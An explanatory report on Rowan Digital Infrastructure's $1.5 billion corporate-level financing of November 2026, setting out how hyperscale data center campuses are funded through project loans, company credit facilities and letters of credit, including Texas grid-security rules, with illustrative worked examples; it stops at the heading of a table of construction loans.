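# Rowan Digital Infrastructure's $1.5 billion financing of November 2026

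## Rowan and how hyperscale data centers are financed

On 12 November 2026, Rowan Digital Infrastructure, a Denver company that develops data center campuses across the United States, announced financings totalling $1.5 billion. Rowan describes the money as corporate-level in POWER Magazine's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure Secures $1.5 Billion in Financing for Hyperscale Development Platform* (2026). This means that Rowan, or a holding company above its projects, borrows the money and can use it on several sites.

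Most of the debt behind a data center comes from banks that lend against a single campus, usually once it has a tenant and a building contract, and are repaid from that campus's rent. Seyfferth (2026), in *Rechenzentrumsentwickler Rowan erhält 1,5 Mrd. Dollar Kredite*, writes that Rowan needs the new loans earlier, before construction starts.

Quinbrook, an investment manager specialising in energy projects, set up Rowan in November 2020. (Quinbrook's *Rowan Digital Infrastructure* gives the year as 2022, which looks like a mistake, since Rowan and its lenders' lawyers both give November 2020.) Quinbrook describes the original plan as a joint venture with Birch Infrastructure to supply data center operators with land and cheap renewable power, a product known in the trade as powered land. Rowan later took on the buildings as well. Quinbrook's *Leading hyperscale data centre developer at the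 heart of the AI boom* reports that Rowan now employs over 175 people and that the consultancy Altman Solon ranks it third among hyperscale developers by capacity. The asset manager Blackstone bought a minority stake in April 2026.

Rowan's customers are hyperscalers, companies such as the large cloud providers that use data center capacity in blocks of tens or hundreds of megawatts. Rowan builds each site to the specifications of a customer that has agreed to lease or buy it (an arrangement called build-to-suit). Its campuses range from 300 MW to more than 1 GW (Rowan, 2026). A 300 MW campus running at full capacity uses about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes.

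A customer can order either a powered shell or a turnkey data center. A powered shell is a finished building with an electricity supply, which the customer fits out with cooling, electrical systems and computers. In a turnkey data center, the developer also pays for and installs the cooling and electrical systems, which are some of the most expensive equipment on the site, and the customer brings only the computers. Milbank (2026), a law firm that represented Rowan, lists a loan of about $3 billion for a turnkey campus at Temple, Texas, and one of $550 million for another Texas campus called Cinco. Each campus is 300 MW, so the loans come to roughly $10 million and $1.8 million per megawatt. A turnkey contract would explain a good part of such a gap, though the lenders may also have financed a different share of each campus's cost.

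### How firm the capacity figures are

In October 2026 Rowan's website listed 230 MW operational, 1.2 GW leased, 1.6 GW of contracted power and a 6 GW pipeline. These figures overlap, so adding them up would count some campuses several times.

The operational figure is the firmest, and it matches a single campus, Bauxite I in Frederick County, Maryland, which has 231 MW by Quinbrook's count. In *Five Years In*, Rowan's chief executive, Daitch (2025), announced on 23 December 2025 that the company had energized the campus and turned it over. Eight days later, in a letter titled *Emissions Unit Construction Activity Prior to Issuance of Air Permit* (2025), the Maryland Department of the Environment ordered Rowan to stop work immediately on the foundations and wiring for the site's emergency generators, because nobody yet had an air permit for them. Amazon Data Services, the permit applicant,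 received it on 25 March 2026, according to the department's *Maryland Department of Environment Approves Air Permit for Frederick Data Center* (2026). Rowan had therefore described the campus as energized and handed over while the occupier still lacked permission to install its backup power.

The 1.2 GW of leased capacity is under contract with customers, but about 1 GW of it was not yet in operation. Rowan's website doesn't break down the total, but the three Bauxite phases (about 625 MW together), Cinco and the first phase of Temple add up to about 1,225 MW. If those are the leased sites, they would account for the whole figure and leave Percheron, a planned 300 MW campus in Oregon, without a tenant. The figure has changed little since April 2026, when Rowan already reported more than 1.2 GW of leases.

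Contracted power is weaker still, because the site may have no tenant and the utility has often agreed to supply the power only at a future date, after building new lines or substations. Rowan reported over 1,500 MW of contracted grid capacity in January 2025, so this figure has grown by at most 100 MW in 21 months. Over nearly the same period, the pipeline grew from just over 2.5 GW, as Rowan reported in February 2025, to 6 GW. Quinbrook expects 1.6 GW of power at Temple and 1 GW at Cinco between 2026 and 2030. Together, that is 1 GW more than all the power Rowan counts as contracted, which suggests that much of the expected supply has no firm agreement.

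The pipeline is the capacity Rowan hopes to build, including sites without a lease or a firm power supply. Quinbrook describes the 6 GW as "under evaluation" and, further down the same page, as "under active development". The first description is safer. Subtracting the contracted power leaves about 4.4 GW, more than two thirds of the total.

Megawatt figures can also measure either the power supplied to a data center or the power available to its computers. Quinbrook gives the Bauxite figure as utility load, meaning the supply from the grid. The computers get less because cooling and other equipment use some of that power. Milbank (2026) reports 230 MW of utility capacity for 200 MW of computing at another developer's campus in Nevada.

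### One campus, from land to refinancing

Bauxite I is further along than any other Rowan campus. It is on the 2,100-acre site of an aluminum smelter that closed in 2010. According to the Maryland Department of the Environment's *Frederick Data Center Sampling/Reports*, Rowan owns three parcels there. Other companies are building on the rest.

A developer buying land also has to pay for studies of the soil, water, fiber routes and grid. At this stage it uses its own money, either equity from its shareholders or cash the company has borrowed in its own name, because a construction bank has nothing to lend against yet. If the site can't be developed, the developer loses what it spent on the studies and recovers only what the land sells for. Buying the land late limits the loss. At Percheron, Rowan began due diligence in late 2022, obtained rezoning in 2023 and closed on the land only in 2024,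 with the last buildings due by 2030, according to Rowan's *Percheron*. If the rezoning had failed, Rowan would have lost what it had spent by then, but it would not have owned 275 acres of Oregon farmland.

The developer often negotiates the power agreement at the same time. A utility that builds a substation for one customer wants assurance that the customer will use it, so it may ask for a deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the utility if the developer fails to meet an obligation. If the project is abandoned, the utility can keep the deposit or collect from the bank, which then claims the money from the developer. If the deposit or letter of credit doesn't cover the cost of the unused equipment, the utility or its other customers pay the rest.

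Permits cost little compared with concrete and transformers, but a refusal can wipe out much of what the developer has already spent. Rowan won approval for its site development plan in Frederick County in January 2024, as it announced in *Bauxite Data Center in Frederick, Maryland Receives Site Development Plan Approval* (2024). Gibson reported in July 2026, in *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development* (2026), that the county had temporarily halted new projects. By then, Rowan had broken ground on all three Bauxite phases. A developer still waiting for approval nearby would have kept paying for land and staff without a start date.

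The lease changes the site's value. Until a tenant signs, the developer has land and permits that some hyperscaler may want. Once the lease is signed, a large company owes rent for years, provided that the developer delivers the building. The tenant has little cash at risk at this point, but it can lose time. A company that has planned its computing around a building opening in 2027 will want remedies if it opens in 2028, including the right to terminate the lease.

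Construction loans are supposed to come next, but Rowan has started building before securing them. According to Quinbrook's timeline, it broke ground at Bauxite I in August 2024 and secured the $975 million loan in January 2025. At Cinco, it broke ground in August 2025 and closed the loan in February 2026. Rowan therefore needed other money for the first five or six months of work, and the obvious candidates are shareholders' equity and company-level borrowing.

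Banks pay out a construction loan in instalments as the work proceeds. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers at Skadden, puts the usual term at three to five years, from construction into the first period of operation. It notes that the loan covers only part of the cost. Equity covers the rest and takes the first loss. The banks lose money only if the campus ends up worth less than the debt, which is most likely if the building is half-finished and the tenant has gone. They therefore expect to see the lease and a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price before they lend. Such a contract makes the contractor responsible for most cost overruns.

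Rowan reached substantial completion at Bauxite I in July 2025, eleven months after breaking ground. Such speed is much of what Rowan sells. Its *Customized data center solutions, accelerated* offers hyperscalers a first phase in as little as 12 to 18 months, on sites that already have permits and power. Yet Rowan's *Glossary / Learning Hub* puts development, from first planning to full operation, at several years. The difference is the time a developer spends at its own risk before the delivery period promised to the customer begins. The rent or sale price has to pay for that risk, including the sites that never worked out.

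Once the tenant is paying rent, construction risk is over and the owner can replace the bank loan with cheaper, longer debt. Messina and colleagues list the common forms: term loans that banks sell on to a wide group of investors, private placements with a few large investors, and asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the rent. These investors lose money if the tenant stops paying, or if it leaves at the end of the lease while the owner still has debt to repay. The developer can fund its next site with cash from selling the campus or from a refinancing larger than the old loan. If the Bauxite I loan has the usual term, it will fall due between the start of 2028 and the start of 2030.

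### Project debt and corporate debt

Rowan sets up a special purpose vehicle early in the development of each campus. This is a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. A consultant's study from February 2023, Rowan Percheron's *Economic Impact Analysis of a Prospective Data Center Development Project*, lists Rowan Percheron, LLC as the client a year before Rowan owned the land. The borrower for the third Maryland phase was Rowan Frederick III, LLC, according to Davis Polk's *Rowan $925 million project financing of three data centers*. The borrower for Cinco was Rowan Cinco LLC. Its debt consisted of a $536 million term loan, a fixed sum due by a set date, and up to $15 million for letters of credit, according to Davis Polk's *Rowan $551 million project financing of Medina County, Texas, data center*.

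This kind of borrowing is called project financing. The lenders take security over the project's assets and expect to be repaid from its income. They usually have little or no recourse, which is the right to pursue the parent company for what the project cannot pay. If Cinco failed, its lenders could take Cinco but not the rent from Bauxite. The separation also protects the lenders on the Maryland buildings, because Cinco's creditors would have no claim on those buildings. Parents do sometimes promise to finish a building or cover overruns, which gives lenders some recourse to the parent for as long as the promise lasts. Davis Polk, which advised on the lenders' side of both loans, mentions no such promise in its summaries, though summaries that short would probably leave it out.

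In corporate-level financing, the developer or a holding company borrows, spends the money where it is needed, and repays it from whatever cash its projects distribute to it. In his December 2025 message, Daitch counted nearly $4 billion of construction loans separately from "hundreds of millions to continue growing our pipeline", which referred to the company's 2025 credit facility.

Lenders to the parent company are paid from a project's cash only after the project's own lenders, a position known as structural subordination. In a hypothetical example, a campus costs $1 billion. Banks lend the project company $800 million, and the parent puts in $200 million, half from shareholders and half from a corporate loan. While the tenant pays, the project company services its bank debt and passes what is left to the parent, which uses it to pay its own lenders. If the tenant leaves and the campus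 sells for $850 million, 15 percent less than it cost, the banks recover their full $800 million. The remaining $50 million goes to the parent, whose lenders recover half of their $100 million, and the shareholders get nothing. If the campus sells for 20 percent less than it cost, the corporate lenders lose all their money unless the parent has other funds to repay them.

The word "senior" in a corporate loan agreement does not change this order, because it ranks the lender only against the parent's other creditors. The order can matter even without a collapse, because project lenders commonly forbid payments to the parent while a building is late or short of cash, and the parent still owes interest on its own debt.

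Corporate lenders can protect themselves in several ways. Messina and colleagues describe holding-company loans for which the parent pledges its shares in the project, so that the lenders can take ownership of it, though they still rank behind the project's banks. The lenders may also control the parent's accounts, claim spare cash for early repayment, or require a say in changes to the main contracts. A company with several campuses gives them several sources of leftover cash. Where a site has no construction loan yet, no bank ranks ahead of them. Their loan there is backed by land, permits and a utility agreement, which are worth far more if a hyperscaler wants the site.

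### Why construction lenders start with the tenant

An ordinary real estate lender starts by estimating what the property would sell for if the borrower stopped paying. A hyperscale campus is hard to value that way because it is very large, built to one customer's specification, and fully usable by only a few companies. Without the lease, a lender can be sure of little value beyond the land and the grid connection.

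The lease gives the lender a claim on years of rent from a company that may be among the most creditworthy in the world. Rowan is six years old, but in at least one case its tenant is Amazon. Messina and colleagues therefore list the tenant's credit, the quality of the expected rent and the risks in the lease ahead of the developer's track record. The risks in the lease need close reading because a strong tenant is no help if it can leave. A lender will want to know how late the building can be before the tenant may terminate the lease, and who pays if costs rise.

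The borrower does not get the full benefit of the tenant's credit, however. The Nevada campus that Milbank describes has a long triple-net lease with an investment-grade hyperscaler, which pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The developer still financed the construction with high-yield notes, which are rated below investment grade. The rent starts only when there is a building to occupy, and until then investors are exposed to the builder as well as the tenant.

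### Who the customers are

Rowan does not name its customers in its own announcements. It calls the Temple customer "a top global technology company" (Rowan, 2026) and the Cinco customer "our hyperscale partner" (Rowan, *News & Perspectives*).

Maryland's public records identify one tenant, Amazon. Large data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and whoever applies for the generators' air permits has to identify itself. In a handout on Bauxite II, Amazon says that it "is entering a lease with Rowan" and that, as tenant and building operator, it will install and run the generators. Its application for the four buildings, which the Maryland Department of the Environment received in February 2026, covers 99 generators. The 92 largest total 253 MW, which is about what the whole phase should draw. Davis Polk's *Rowan $1.2 billion project financing of four data centers* lists the buildings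 at 55 to 66 MW each, so Amazon appears to be leasing the whole phase.

The evidence that Amazon leases Bauxite I is less direct. Rowan owns the land, Amazon Data Services holds the generator permit, and the state calls the four buildings at that address an Amazon project. If Amazon leases both phases, it accounts for around 460 MW, well over a third of the capacity Rowan has leased. Societe Generale's *Data Center Alley* gives the third phase's capacity as 164 MW. The announcements by Rowan and its lenders don't name a tenant for that phase or for the Texas campuses.

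It is less clear what the buildings will be used for than who will use them. Rowan's website says that Bauxite delivers capacity "for cloud and AI workloads" but doesn't say how much is for each. Amazon's handout describes a data center only as a place that holds computing machines and stores digital data. In describing Temple, Rowan uses the phrase "cloud and AI infrastructure" for its business in general and doesn't say what the customer will run there. A hyperscaler could in any case change the kind of work it does after moving in, and Rowan's lenders would have little reason to mind as long as it kept paying the same rent.

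## The $1.5 billion announced in November 2026

Rowan describes the $1.5 billion as financing for its "hyperscale development platform" in the headline of its press release, which POWER Magazine carried. The phrase seems to mean Rowan's whole development business rather than a particular campus. The summary refers to "corporate-level financings", so there are at least two.

In the headline and summary, Rowan does not name the lenders or give interest rates, repayment dates or collateral (the assets that lenders could claim). It also does not say how large each financing is, how much it has drawn, which Rowan company owes the money or when each deal closed. The loans could have closed before 12 November, and on different days. The full release may include some of these details.

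The exact total may be slightly above $1.5 billion, because Rowan has rounded down before. The headline figure in Rowan Digital Infrastructure's *Rowan Secures $1.2 Billion for Hyperscale Data Center Expansion and Sustainability Initiatives* (2025) combined a $925 million construction loan and a $300 million company credit facility, which total $1.225 billion.

### Whether the total includes older debt

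The new financings could be separate from the $300 million facility, enlarge it or replace it. If they are separate, Rowan has up to $1.8 billion of company-level credit. If the $1.5 billion includes the old facility or pays it off, the increase is $1.2 billion.

The limited evidence favors the larger figure. Rowan's summary uses the verb "add", and Seyfferth, writing in the German trade press, calls the loans new. But a loan that pays off an older one is also new, so the question remains open.

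Developers do announce replacement credit facilities at their full size. In December 2026, Vesper Energy (2026), a Texas solar and battery developer, announced that it had refinanced its corporate credit facility and enlarged it to $235 million. Only the amount above the old facility's limit is new borrowing power.

### Why a credit total is not cash

A credit total is the most that lenders have agreed to provide. A borrower usually receives a term loan at closing, though some lenders pay it out in stages. With a revolving credit facility, which works like a credit card, the borrower draws money as needed and may receive nothing on the first day. It usually has to meet conditions for each draw, such as having no default on its other debts. Lenders to a developer may also cap draws at a fraction of what its sites are worth. A developer whose projects are going badly can therefore lose access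 to the unused credit just when it needs cash.

A revolving facility can also fund more spending than its limit over time. If a developer draws $200 million for land and grid deposits, repays it when those sites get construction loans, and then draws the $200 million again, the developer has funded $400 million of early work with a $200 million facility.

Letters of credit, by contrast, don't give the developer any money. A bank's promise can replace a cash deposit the developer would otherwise have to make, but the developer can't use it to buy land or pay staff.

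Suppose a $1.5 billion total consisted of a $700 million term loan, a $400 million revolving facility and $400 million for letters of credit. These figures are invented, and Rowan's mix may be completely different. The developer could spend at most $1.1 billion at any one time. If it first had to pay off $300 million of older loans, it would have $800 million left, of which only $400 million would be cash on the first day.

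Letters of credit made up less than 3 percent of the Cinco financing, by Davis Polk's figures, so nearly all of the total was money that could be spent. The share could be larger in a company-level financing, because a developer often has to give a utility its guarantee before the site has a construction loan. Rowan's 2025 facility included letters of credit, but it is unclear from the headline and summary of the November announcement whether the new financings do.

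### What $1.5 billion could pay for

Two calculations give a sense of scale. Both treat the whole $1.5 billion as money that Rowan can spend, which is generous.

- Spread over the pipeline: Rowan Digital Infrastructure gives its pipeline as 6 GW, or 6,000 MW. Dividing $1.5 billion by 6,000 MW gives $250,000 per MW.
- Spent on construction at Temple's rate: White & Case, the law firm that advised the lead bank on the Temple loan, puts it at $2.9 billion for 300 MW, or about $9.7 million per MW. At that rate, $1.5 billion would build about 155 MW.

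The pipeline figure comes to $75 million for a 300 MW campus, less than 3 percent of the Temple loan. That would pay for very little of a building, but it could cover much of the work before construction. Percheron, a campus of that size in Oregon, is on 275 acres, so $75 million would be more than $270,000 an acre. Farmland costs far less, which would leave money for studies, permits and deposits to the utility.

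Rowan won't spend the money evenly across its sites, because it will drop some and others already have land and construction loans. Without the 1.6 GW for which Rowan has contracted power, the average rises to about $340,000 per MW, which is still consistent with early-stage development.

The Temple calculation counts only debt. The owner also has to put in equity, so $1.5 billion would build less than 155 MW at Temple's cost. But Temple is a turnkey campus, which is more expensive to build. At Cinco's $1.8 million of debt per megawatt, $1.5 billion would match the construction debt on more than 800 MW, so the size of the financing doesn't rule out construction.

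Rowan is more likely to use the $1.5 billion mainly for early development than for construction, because it is already building more than that sum could finance. *Can a developer turn data centers' reputation around?* (Roberts, 2026) puts the capacity under construction at roughly 2 GW across Maryland, Texas and Oregon, which looks high beside 1.6 GW of contracted power and may include later phases. Debt for 2 GW would come to about $3.7 billion at Cinco's debt per gigawatt and $19 billion at Temple's, so $1.5 billion would not replace the construction loans Rowan has been taking out one project at a time. Early development also fits Seyfferth's account that Rowan needs the money before it breaks ground, and it was the stated purpose of the 2025 facility.

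The money could also plausibly go toward the owner's share of a campus's cost. If the banks' $2.9 billion covered 80 percent of the cost of Temple (the real share isn't known), the owner would have to provide the other $725 million. A company loan of $1.5 billion could cover that share at two such campuses, with almost nothing left for the rest of the pipeline. The $250,000 average would then be a poor indication of how the money was spent.

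### Who gets paid in a good year and a bad one

Structural subordination matters most when a campus fails and its owner has to sell it, but it also affects lenders in a year when the campus earns less than planned.

A hypothetical campus has five equal buildings and one tenant. In a good year, the tenant pays $120 million in rent. The project company spends $10 million on costs that the tenant doesn't cover and pays its own lenders $80 million in interest and principal. It passes the remaining $30 million to the parent company, which owes its lenders $20 million that year. In a bad year, one building is out of use and the tenant pays no rent for it.

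| Millions of dollars | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rent | 120 | 96 |
| Campus costs | 10 | 10 |
| Paid to the project's lenders | 80 | 80 |
| Left for the parent | 30 | 6 |
| Owed to the parent's lenders | 20 | 20 |
| Parent's surplus or shortfall | +10 | −14 |

Rent falls by a fifth. The project's lenders still receive everything they are due, but the cash that reaches the parent falls by four fifths, leaving it with $6 million to pay $20 million.

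The parent may not get even the $6 million, because the project's lenders can block payments to it when cash is short. Suppose they allow payments only if the campus earns at least 1.2 times the year's debt payments, or $96 million after costs. In the good year the campus earns $110 million, so the parent can be paid. In the bad year it earns $86 million, so the $6 million stays in the project company and the parent has to find the whole $20 million elsewhere. It could use its savings, ask its shareholders or draw on a revolving facility, if the lenders still allow it. Otherwise the parent defaults, even though the campus has paid its own lenders on time.

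A second campus with the same debts would help, because in a good year it would send the parent $30 million, enough to pay the parent's lenders with $10 million left over. It would help less if both campuses had the same tenant, or if the second were still under construction and earning no rent.

Most of Rowan's capacity is at that earlier stage, so the company can't yet collect rent from many campuses. Lenders to a developer in this position may expect repayment from sources other than rent, such as construction loans. When a site gets a construction loan, the project company can sometimes use part of it to reimburse the parent for land and deposits, and the parent can use that cash to repay its own lenders. If the site never gets one, the parent's lenders have to wait for money from another source.

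## The $300 million company credit facility of 2025

On 11 September 2025, Rowan Digital Infrastructure announced a $300 million corporate credit facility "for investment in early-stage development projects", together with a construction loan for its Maryland campus. The corporate facility consists of a term loan and a letter of credit facility.

Apterra, an infrastructure lender, provided the facility and was its sole bookrunner, the firm that offers a loan to other lenders and records how much each will take. Investec, Standard Chartered and Celtic Bank arranged the deal with Apterra. Institutional investors offered more money than Rowan sought, which shows that lenders liked the terms, but a high interest rate could be the reason. Rowan did not publish the rate, the repayment date, the collateral or the split between the loan and the letters of credit.

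The cash part is a term loan rather than a revolving facility, so Rowan probably can't reborrow what it repays. A fast-growing developer with this kind of loan soon has to go back to lenders, and Rowan announced its next company-level financings 14 months later.

### Was it the "first of its kind"?

Rowan's chief financial officer, Kevin Mammel, called the facility "first of its kind" but did not explain what was new about it. If he meant company-level borrowing for early development, he was wrong. Like Rowan, wind and solar developers have to secure land, pay for grid studies and give utilities security years before a bank will lend against a project. They were using company-level loans and letters of credit for this long before 2025. Vesper Energy enlarged a corporate facility of this kind in December 2026. Rowan's owner at the time, Quinbrook, invests mainly in energy, so it would have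 known this kind of borrowing well.

Before this facility, Apterra had already arranged a company-level loan to another data center business that summer. Wilson (2025), in *TierPoint Parent Closes Upsized $250MM Term Loan*, reported in July that the loan went to TierPoint's parent, partly to fund expansion. TierPoint was easier to assess as a borrower because it already ran data centers for business customers and had issued asset-backed debt, while Rowan had only just finished building its first campus.

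Rowan's may still have been the first company-level facility to combine a loan and letters of credit for a developer of single-tenant hyperscale campuses, most of which had no income. Rowan offered no comparison that would confirm or refute this narrower claim.

### What a developer pays for before construction

Early-stage costs differ in how much the developer gets back if it abandons the site.

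| Cost | What the developer can recover |
|---|---|
| Land option | Nothing, but it avoids buying the land |
| Purchased land | The resale price |
| Grid and soil studies | Usually nothing |
| Security for the utility | Whatever is left after unpaid bills |
| Payments for new lines and substations | Little, once the utility has spent the money |
| Permits and design | Nothing, unless a buyer wants the same project |
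| Transformers and other equipment | Part of the price, through reuse, resale or cancellation |

A land option gives the developer the right to buy a property at an agreed price before a certain date. The option costs much less than the land. If the grid study goes badly, the developer lets the option expire and loses only the price of the option.

In Texas, an option may not be enough to show control of a site. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law on large electricity users, requires a developer to show that it has "an ownership interest, lease, or another legal interest acceptable to the commission". An option would have to qualify under the last of these. If the state's Public Utility Commission doesn't accept it, the developer has to buy or lease the land before it knows whether the grid can supply the site.

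The first grid study is cheap by comparison. Texas charges $100,000, whatever the size of the project, and a developer that later asks for more capacity pays again. The developer can put any unused part of the fee toward later obligations only at the same site, according to Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads*, so it loses that credit if it gives up the site.

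Equipment can cost far more, and the developer may have to order it before finding a customer. The largest transformers often take two years or more to arrive. Rowan offers hyperscalers a first phase in as little as 12 to 18 months, so it can't wait for a signed lease before ordering a transformer with that lead time. Manufacturers usually want a deposit with the order and further payments as the work proceeds, so cancelling costs more as time passes.

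If a site fails, a developer with several campuses can send the transformer to another site with matching voltage and specifications, though it can't reuse the soil study or the county's zoning approval. Buying standard equipment for several sites at once therefore makes a failed site less expensive. A company-level loan suits this approach because the developer can buy the equipment before deciding where it will go.

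### How a letter of credit works

A letter of credit given to a utility goes through four steps.

1. The utility demands security. Its agreement with the developer sets the amount, the forms it will accept and, usually, a minimum credit rating for the bank.
2. The bank issues the letter to the utility. Before doing so, it checks that the developer still meets the conditions of its credit facility. The letter uses up part of the facility's limit, but no cash changes hands.
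3. The developer pays the bank a fee each year, calculated as a percentage of the letter's amount. Many letters run for a year and renew automatically. If the bank refuses to renew and the developer can't find a replacement, the utility can usually claim the full amount before the letter expires.
4. The utility returns the letter or draws on it. It returns the letter once the developer has met its obligations. If the developer defaults, the utility sends the bank a written demand in the form that the letter specifies.

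The bank then has to pay if the documents are in order, without investigating whether the developer defaulted or whether the utility's bill is fair. A developer that disputes the bill has to pursue the utility afterwards, while the bank immediately seeks repayment from the developer or turns the sum into a loan. A letter of credit can therefore become ordinary debt within days, when the project has just failed.

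### Security for a 300 MW site in Texas

Senate Bill 6 directed the Public Utility Commission to write common rules for large new electricity users and allowed it to set security as an amount per megawatt. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* describes the draft that the commission published in March 2026 for users of 75 MW or more. The draft would have required security of $50,000 per megawatt, in the form of cash, a letter of credit or another company's promise to pay (a guaranty). It would also have charged a separate, non-refundable fee at the same rate.

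The commission softened the rule before adopting it on 18 September 2026. It dropped the non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start using their power, as DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports. The final rule still provides for security. Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026) explains how utilities must return it but gives no final rate, so the calculation here uses the draft's $50,000 per megawatt:

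300 MW × $50,000 per MW = $15 million

That amount equals the limit on letters of credit in the construction financing for Cinco, Rowan's 300 MW campus near San Antonio. The match may be a coincidence, because the financing closed a month before the commission published its draft and Davis Polk doesn't specify what the letters secure.

Suppose the developer gives up on the site while it owes the utility $4 million for engineering and equipment. Under the draft, the utility would have returned only 20 percent of the security. It would have used the rest to cover unpaid bills and then to reduce the costs it recovers from other customers. Under the adopted rule, the utility keeps only what the developer owes.

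| Millions of dollars | March draft | Adopted rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Non-refundable fee | 15 | 0 |
| Security posted (adopted rate assumed) | 15 | 15 |
| Security the utility keeps | 12 | 4 |
| Security the developer gets back | 3 | 11 |
| Developer's loss to the utility | 27 | 4 |

The change makes an abandoned site much less expensive for the developer and for any company-level lender behind it, but the loss can still exceed $15 million. If the utility has already ordered $25 million of equipment for the campus, the developer may still owe, under its agreement, the $10 million that the security doesn't cover.

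The adopted rule also gives the developer more time. A utility has to tell ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas, when a customer isn't using the capacity it reserved. The draft required this six months after a missed date for connecting to the grid, but the final version allows 24 months, measured against the project's overall schedule. The utility then has 60 days to settle the bills and return the remaining security. A developer with a late project can therefore keep its place longer, although it pays for the letter of credit throughout.

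### Cash or a letter of credit

Suppose the developer has to keep $15 million of security in place for three years. If it borrows the cash at 9 percent, it pays $1.35 million a year in interest, or about $4 million in all. A letter of credit with an annual fee of 3 percent costs $450,000 a year, or $1.35 million over the three years. Both rates are illustrative. The gap would be smaller if the utility paid interest on the deposit.

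The bigger advantage is that the developer keeps the $15 million of borrowed cash for land and equipment. At $50,000 per megawatt, security for the nearly 2 GW that Rowan had under construction or in advanced development in September 2025 would come to about $100 million, a third of the facility. Security for the 6 GW pipeline Rowan reported a year later would take the full $300 million. These figures are only rough estimates, because Rowan's sites aren't all in Texas and utilities elsewhere have their own terms.

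If the site fails, the developer loses the same amount whether it posted a cash deposit or a letter of credit. Although it has already found the money for a deposit, it must find the money for a letter of credit after the failure. If a wider slump has stopped several projects, it could face demands from several utilities at once. A developer that treats letters of credit as free money can therefore run short of cash.

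Utilities may also accept a guaranty, which doesn't tie up cash or bank credit. A young developer's guaranty is worth little, because the company might fail along with the project. A hyperscaler's would be worth much more, but a hyperscaler has little reason to give one before committing to the site.

### What the lender relies on without a tenant

If a site has no lease, a company-level lender has to estimate what another buyer would pay for it as it stands. Land with a firm date for power and the right permits can be worth much more than the same land without them, because a competing developer could save years by buying it. The lender therefore wants to be able to take over the project company, which holds the land, the power agreement and the permits, rather than just the land. Even then, a buyer may need the utility's consent to use the power agreement.

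The lender also depends on the developer's judgment. A company that has repeatedly turned farmland into leased campuses is more likely to do it again, and to drop a bad site before spending much on it. Mammel said that the 2025 facility showed the strength of Rowan's balance sheet. But Rowan had only one completed campus at the time, so its lenders must have given considerable weight to its signed leases, the sites it was developing and its owners' willingness to put in more money.

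A lender can reduce the risk by limiting how much the developer borrows against each stage. It might lend 30 percent of a site's cost before a power agreement is signed and 70 percent afterward, or refuse to count sites in any one state beyond a certain share of the total. It can also wait until a customer is close to signing. Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Development Loan Facility with Macquarie Group* describes a pre-lease loan whose first $100 million is for campuses on which the developer was already in advanced talks with a hyperscaler.

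### Repayment when the construction loan closes

The early lender's simplest exit is a construction loan for the site. Whether that loan provides cash to repay the early lender depends on how the construction banks treat money the developer has already spent.

For example, a campus might cost $900 million, including $60 million that the parent company has already borrowed and spent on land, studies and equipment. If banks lend 80 percent of the cost, or $720 million, the owner has to provide the other $180 million.

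The banks may count the $60 million toward the owner's share. If they do, the owner has to add only $120 million, but the parent still owes its lenders $60 million. Those lenders have to wait for rent, a refinancing or a sale to repay them, and they now rank behind $720 million of bank debt on that campus.

Alternatively, the project company may use its first draw on the construction loan to reimburse the parent, which then repays its lenders. The campus still costs $900 million, so the shareholders have to put in the full $180 million, which is $60 million more than they otherwise would. If they don't have the extra money, the construction loan can't be used to repay the early lenders, and the early loan becomes long-term debt of the parent.

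Letters of credit are easier to replace. The project's banks can issue a new letter to the utility, which then returns the old one. This frees the developer's company-level credit for use at another site. The Cinco financing included a letter of credit facility that could serve this purpose.

### No power, no permit, no lease

Power has become the hardest of the three to predict in Texas. By August 2026, requests to connect to the ERCOT grid totalled 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers. The grid's record hourly demand is 91.1 GW, according to Novaknown. Many of the proposed projects will never be built, and some developers probably requested power at several sites, intending to use only one. Serious developers still have to wait while ERCOT works out which requests are real.

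In June, ERCOT had decided to study projects in groups instead of one by one, starting with a group called Batch Zero. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) limits that group to projects that meet "certain study maturity and commitment criteria". A developer that can pay for studies and show commitment sooner has a better chance of getting in, which makes early funding more valuable. Utility Dive reported at the time that the transmission plan for Batch Zero was due in the fall of 2027 and that applications for the next batch would open that summer.

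The schedule slipped within two months. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all the data centers in the queue, and ERCOT delayed Batch Zero (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Developers that don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the local community could lose access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*).

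Rowan is exposed to such delays because the construction loans for Temple and Cinco leave out about 2 GW of the power Quinbrook expects there by 2030. Rowan hasn't said how much of that 2 GW is in the queue.

Even if power is delayed rather than refused, the developer pays interest while it waits. At 9 percent, that is $5.4 million a year on $60 million of early-stage borrowing. If the loan falls due before the power arrives, the developer also has to refinance a site that looks worse than it did when the lender first approved it.

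A site can have power and still fail to get a permit. Frederick County, Maryland, for example, paused new data center projects in July 2026. A developer caught by such a pause can resell the land, perhaps at a farmland price, and use the transformers elsewhere, but it can't move its grid connection to another county. Developers reduce this risk by getting the zoning decision before they buy the land, as Rowan did at Percheron in Oregon, though this works only if the landowner is willing to wait.

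If a site has power and permits but no tenant, the lender has the most to sell. Another developer might take over the site, or a hyperscaler might buy it. In Texas, the 24-month allowance gives the owner more time to find a customer before the utility reports the capacity as unused. Meanwhile, the owner keeps paying interest, property taxes and letter of credit fees without collecting any rent.

Such vacancies tend to occur together, which is a danger for a company-level lender. Having several campuses helps when the problem is local, such as bad soil at one site or a refusal by one county. But if the few companies that lease whole campuses decided to build less, every unleased site in the country would lose value at once, and the lender would be trying to sell Rowan's sites while other lenders were selling theirs.

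## Construction loans for the Maryland and Texas campuses

Three of Rowan's campuses are past the early stage and have construction loans: Bauxite in Maryland, and Cinco and Temple in Texas. Rowan announced five loans for them between January 2025 and May 2026, totaling about $6.6 billion, more than four times the company-level financing of November 2026.

| Loan | Announced | Amount ($ million) | Capacity (MW) | Debt per MW ($ million) |
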